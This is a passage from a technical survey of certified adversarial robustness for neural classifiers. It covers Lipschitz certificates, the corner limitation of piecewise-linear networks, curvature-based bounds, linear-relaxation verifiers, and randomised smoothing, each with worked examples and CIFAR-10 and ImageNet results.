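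Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, and the gap between the class scores is 1 − 0.1 · x₁ + |x₂|. The gap's exact Lipschitz constant is √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1.005. The gap at (0, 0) is 1, so the certified radius there is 1/1.005, or about 0.995. The true radius is 10, because the nearest tie is at (10, 0). The constant is large because the gap changes quickly along x₂, but moving along x₂ from the origin only widens the gap. A local Lipschitz constant does not help, because it is also about 1.005 in every region around the origin.

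In general, the exact Lipschitz constant of the gap gives the true radius only if the gap falls at the maximum rate all the way to the nearest tie.

### Signed distance classifiers

The certificate is always exact if the score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. Brau and colleagues call networks designed to have this property "signed distance classifiers."

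For example, suppose a classifier separates the inside of a circle of radius 1 from the outside, and its score is the signed distance to the circle, which is the input's length minus 1. At (3, 4) the score is 4 and its gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 4 against the gradient leads to the nearest point on the circle, which is also (0.6, 0.8). The score therefore equals the true robustness radius, and the smallest successful attack moves against the gradient.

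*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) points out that every two-class classifier has such a score, so in principle one could replace the classifier's scores with it without changing any prediction. But computing the distance to a trained network's boundary means solving the hard verification problem again, so the network would have to learn the signed distance directly.

A signed distance has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Brau and colleagues note that, conversely, a score with a gradient of length 1 is a signed distance near the boundary if it is smooth there. This can fail without smoothness. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, but it equals 1 at (1, 1), which is 1.41 away from the nearest zero, at the origin.

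### The corner problem

In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) used this function to show what piecewise-linear networks cannot do. Leino assumes that the certifier has the exact constant and that training may choose the scores. Certification is then complete for a family of functions if, for every decision boundary in the family, some member has that boundary and the certifier can certify every robust input for it.

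Lipschitz certification is complete in this sense for the family of all Lipschitz functions. The proof extends the distance construction of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson from a finite set of inputs to every input. The predicted class gets a score of d(x), the distance from x to the boundary, and every other class gets 0. If x and x′ have different classes, the line between them crosses the boundary at some point a, so d(x) + d(x′) ≤ ‖x − a‖ + ‖a − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖. The constant for each pair of classes is therefore at most 1, and the certified radius equals the true radius, d(x).

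The result fails for piecewise-linear networks, which include those with ReLU, MinMax or absolute-value activations. At radius ε, the certified region ends where the margin equals ε times the constant. In a piecewise-linear network, this edge consists of flat pieces, but the edge of the truly robust region can be curved.

The boundary of max(x₁, x₂) has a right-angled corner at the origin. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, that corner is the nearest boundary point, so the points at distance ε from the boundary form a quarter circle. The certificate covers only points where x₁ or x₂ is at least ε, which leaves a square of side ε uncertified. The quarter circle encloses 79% of this square, and the certifier rejects the other 21% even though the points there are robust.

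With d inputs and d perpendicular planes meeting at the corner, the square becomes a d-dimensional cube, and the quarter circle becomes a piece of a ball:

| Inputs | Share of the uncertified cube that is truly non-robust | Largest true radius in the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.41ε |
| 3 | 52% | 1.73ε |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.16ε |

With 784 inputs, an uncertified point could have a true radius of almost 28ε. This is a thought experiment about volume and does not show how many real images lie near such corners.

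Leino also proves that exact local constants do not solve the problem, and suggests that some methods based on linear relaxation share it.

### Rounding the corner with more units

A piecewise-linear network can approximate the curve if it has enough pieces. Replacing max(x₁, x₂) with

max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2)

changes neither the decision boundary nor the Lipschitz constant, but the score at (1, 1) rises from 1 to 1.41, the exact distance. With two pieces, the certified radius in the worst direction is 71% of the true one. With three it is 92%, and with eleven evenly spaced directions it is 99.7%. Covering all directions this way takes exponentially many pieces as the number of inputs grows, although a deep network can have far more pieces than units.

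Leino tested how many hidden units the extra pieces require, using artificial data with two inputs and points at least 0.5 from a boundary with such a corner. Two hidden MinMax units are enough to classify every point robustly. After GloRo training, a network with 20 hidden units certified more points than the two-unit design, but certifying nearly all of them took 200 units.

The smaller networks tended to learn a blunter corner. Having too few units may therefore not only make the certifier reject robust inputs but also cause wrong predictions. This would fit the lower ordinary accuracy of networks trained for certification, but the experiment is too small to show that a shortage of units is the cause.

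Adding units may also not help on new data. Rounding a corner reduces the training loss only if the corner is close to a training input. The certifier may therefore reject a test input near another corner, even though the prediction is correct and robust. For this reason, Leino recommends smooth activations that also preserve the length of gradients.

LipNeXt, the strongest Lipschitz network in the 2026 comparisons, still uses a piecewise-linear activation. Hu and colleagues prove that this activation, with a fixed rotation before and after it, can reproduce MinMax exactly. LipNeXt's gains from greater width are consistent with Leino's argument about capacity but are not a test of it. Kuang and colleagues tried a cosine and sine pair, which is smooth and preserves length, as Leino recommends, but they did not measure certified accuracy.

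### The 2018 objection to Lipschitz defences

An earlier objection concerned which functions a network can represent while keeping its layer-product bound small. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, agreed that Lipschitz certificates could be strong in principle. They found that 95% of MNIST images are at least a Euclidean distance of 4.06 from the nearest image of another class. A suitable Lipschitz function could therefore certify those images at a radius of 2.03, although the function in their proof memorises the data.

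But a ReLU network may be unable to represent such a function with a tight layer-product bound. To show this, Huster and colleagues follow the network's output along a straight line through the inputs. They define the output's "intrinsic variability" as the sum of the sizes of all changes in its slope, plus the size of the slope at each far end. This is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for a straight line of slope 1, and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|, whose slope changes from −1 to 1.

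ReLU never increases this variability, and a weighted sum increases it by at most the sum of the absolute weights. If the product of the layers' l-infinity norms is k, the output's variability along the line is at most 2k. A network that computes |x| must therefore have k of at least 2, although the exact constant is 1. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and ten turns has variability 10 × 2 + 2 = 22, so k must be at least 11. The radius certified using k is then at most one eleventh of the radius the exact constant gives, however well the network is trained.

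Huster and colleagues claim that the limit carries over to the Euclidean norm because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its l-infinity norm. That inequality fails for the column (1, 1), whose spectral norm is 1.41 and whose l-infinity norm is 1, and it would not imply the claim even if it held. But Brau and colleagues cite a related 2019 result by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the length of the gradient.

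On MNIST, penalising the layer product enlarged the certified radii only up to a point, and adding layers helped little. Huster and colleagues attributed the weak certificates to underfitting, because they were about as weak on the training data as on new data. They called for "universal Lipschitz networks", which could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

### Networks that can approximate every Lipschitz function

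Activations that preserve length largely resolve this objection. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, which sorts the units within each group. With groups of two, it is the same as MinMax. They proved that GroupSort networks with norm-constrained weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for the l-infinity norm and does not transfer directly to the Euclidean norm.

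Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a Euclidean version for ReLU networks whose layers add their input back:

x − τ · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b), with τ at most 2/‖W‖².

Every such layer is 1-Lipschitz. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, it computes MinMax exactly, mapping (x, y) to (max(x, y), min(x, y)). The networks can therefore form the maximum and minimum of any two functions they represent. They can also match any two values at any two points, provided the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. By a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, networks with these two properties can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region.

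The first theorem of Murari and colleagues leaves the initial weight matrix unconstrained and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, so a certifier would still have to establish that constant. Their second theorem constrains every layer, so the bound of 1 follows from the design, and it needs only a fixed number of units per layer. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no such result for networks with several outputs, but Murari and colleagues state that a lemma extends their first theorem to that case.

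Leino's limit still applies despite these theorems. The networks can approximate a signed distance as closely as desired, but a closer approximation may require a larger network.

### Curvature certificates

A certifier can also use the gradient at the input, together with a limit on how fast the gradient can change. This limit is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, which Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) call the curvature constant in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*.

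Let m be the gap to a rival class, s the length of the gap's gradient at x, and C a curvature bound for the gap. At distance ε, the slope is at most s + Cε, so the gap is at least m − sε − Cε²/2. Setting this to zero gives the certified radius

(√(s² + 2Cm) − s) / C.

Suppose m = 1, s = 1 and the exact Lipschitz constant of the gap is 4, which gives a certified radius of 0.25. With C = 2, the curvature certificate gives a radius of 0.62. The two radii are equal at C = 24, and with C = 30 the curvature certificate gives only 0.23. A certifier can compute both radii and keep the larger.

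Curvature also limits how slowly the gap can close. If s² is at least 2Cm, an adversarial example provably exists just beyond the distance (s − √(s² − 2Cm))/C. With m = 1, s = 1 and C = 0.4, the true radius against that rival is between 0.85 and 1.38. For one CIFAR-10 network, this method proved that at most 49.74% of images were classified correctly and robust at radius 36/255, while the certified accuracy was 47.16%. An ordinary attack gave a slightly tighter upper limit of 48.46%.

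The certificate excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. It also needs an upper bound on the curvature, which can be loose for the same reasons as a Lipschitz bound. If g feeds into f, Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature of the combination by

C_g · L_f + C_f · L_g²,

where L and C are the Lipschitz and curvature constants of each part. For three layers with C = 2 and L = 2, the bound is 56. If L is 1 for every layer, the curvatures simply add up to 6, so 1-Lipschitz layers help here too.

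Entesari and colleagues added a curvature penalty to a small 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 46.6% at radius 36/255 and from 26.5% to 31.6% at 108/255, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.2% to 53.2%.

An earlier curvature method by Singla and Feizi can find the exact radius for some inputs. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) explains that the method minimises half the squared distance from x plus a multiple η of the score gap. If η is small enough relative to the curvature, this sum is convex, so standard optimisation finds its minimum. If the gap is zero there, no point on the boundary is closer to x, and the certificate equals the true radius.

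### Verifiers that follow the network's structure

Some verifiers need no Lipschitz constant because they model the individual units. A complete verifier for ReLU networks can use the same kind of mixed-integer encoding as LipMIP, but it searches for an adversarial example instead of the largest gradient. It can find the true radius to any desired precision by repeatedly halving the range of possible radii, but it also scales poorly.

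Linear relaxation is faster but incomplete. It replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, then propagates these lines through the network. The resulting bounds depend on the direction of the input change, unlike a Lipschitz constant. In the example at the start of this section, |x₂| equals ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂). Since ReLU(v) is at least v/2, the sum is at least x₂/2 − x₂/2 = 0. The gap is therefore at least 1 − 0.1 · x₁, which certifies the full radius of 10. The exact Lipschitz constant certifies only 0.995.

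The errors from the linear bounds accumulate in deep networks, and the verifier has to run again for every input. Brau and colleagues consider even relaxed verification too slow for real-time use.

A simpler method uses only the piece of the network that contains the input. Each gap is linear within that piece, so a formula gives the distance from the input to where the gap would reach zero. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) takes the smaller of that distance and the distance to the edge of the piece. At (0, 0.5) in the same example, the edge is 0.5 away, so the certified radius is 0.5. The exact Lipschitz constant gives 1.49 there, and the true radius is slightly over 10.

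### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that its rate of change is known in advance. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original "base" classifier on many noisy copies, and predicts the class that the base classifier returns most often. The base classifier can be any program, including a large transformer with no useful Lipschitz bound.

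Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the base classifier chooses the top class and the runner-up on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed prediction cannot change within the Euclidean radius

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

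Brau and colleagues show that the smoothing certificate is also a Lipschitz certificate. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of each class probability is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so the difference between two of these values is 2/σ-Lipschitz. Dividing that difference by 2/σ gives the formula. If a flat boundary at distance d separates the base classifier's two classes, then p_A = Φ(d/σ) and the formula gives exactly d. Leino notes that smoothing also produces curved boundaries and curved certified regions, and suggests this may be one reason smoothing succeeds.

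The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still change its prediction after a tiny alteration to the input.

### The cost of sampling

The exact probabilities are usually unknown, so the certifier estimates them from n noisy copies of the input and uses a confidence interval. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) ran their experiments in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* with a 0.1% risk per input that the interval is wrong.

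The number of samples limits the radius even if every vote agrees. At this risk level, 10,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound on p_A of only 0.9993, which for σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.60. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises to 1.91.

Many certifiers avoid estimating p_B by replacing it with 1 − p_A, but they then cannot certify anything when p_A is below one half. Estimating both probabilities requires confidence intervals that hold for all classes at once. The usual correction divides the permitted risk of error by the number of classes, which makes the intervals wide for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues group unlikely classes together, which typically leaves three to five groups and gives narrower intervals.

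Smoothing reaches much larger radii on ImageNet than Lipschitz networks. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) started from a pretrained system that removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying. They certified 53.9% of images at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. But each image took about seven seconds, the guarantee is probabilistic, and they chose the best of three noise levels for each radius.

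### Adding a Lipschitz bound to smoothing

The smoothing formula has to allow for a base classifier that jumps from one class to another. If the base classifier's score has a known Lipschitz constant, such a jump is impossible and a larger certificate may be available.

Suppose a score lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant L. Smoothing alone gives the averaged score a Lipschitz bound of 1/(σ√(2π)), and the base score gives it a bound of L. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues prove the combined bound

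L · erf(1 / (2√2 · L · σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. It is never larger than either separate bound. The advantage is greatest when the two are equal, for example when L = 1 and σ = 0.4. The combined bound is then 0.79, which makes the certified radius about 26% larger.

They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 by design. All three methods divide the margin by a Lipschitz bound, and the table gives certified accuracy in percent:

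| Bound | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz only | 40.0 | 27.2 | 9.2 | 0.004 |
| Smoothing only | 47.9 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Combined | 52.6 | 39.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The combined method certifies the most images at each radius, but it takes over 200 times as long as the Lipschitz certificate and keeps the sampling risk.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) combine a Lipschitz bound L with the usual smoothing radius. Their theorem replaces the rate 1/σ with one that depends on L and the class probability. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the standard rate is 8.3, while the new rate is about 7.0 at an input where the class probability is 0.5. The advantage disappears as the probability approaches 1, so the Lipschitz bound helps most when the classifier is uncertain.

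On a CIFAR-10 network called LiResNet, the adjusted radii brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack, but Delattre and colleagues present them as approximations. They estimated the local Lipschitz constants by gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest point. They also computed the new rate only at the input, but a proof needs a bound on the rate throughout the certified ball.

A proven upper bound on L would fix the first problem, and for networks built to be Lipschitz, the bound need not be very loose. For LiResNet trained with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the layer product was 6 and the local estimate was 4.8. For an ordinary ResNet-110 trained with the same noise, the layer product was about 9.7 billion and the local estimate was 19.
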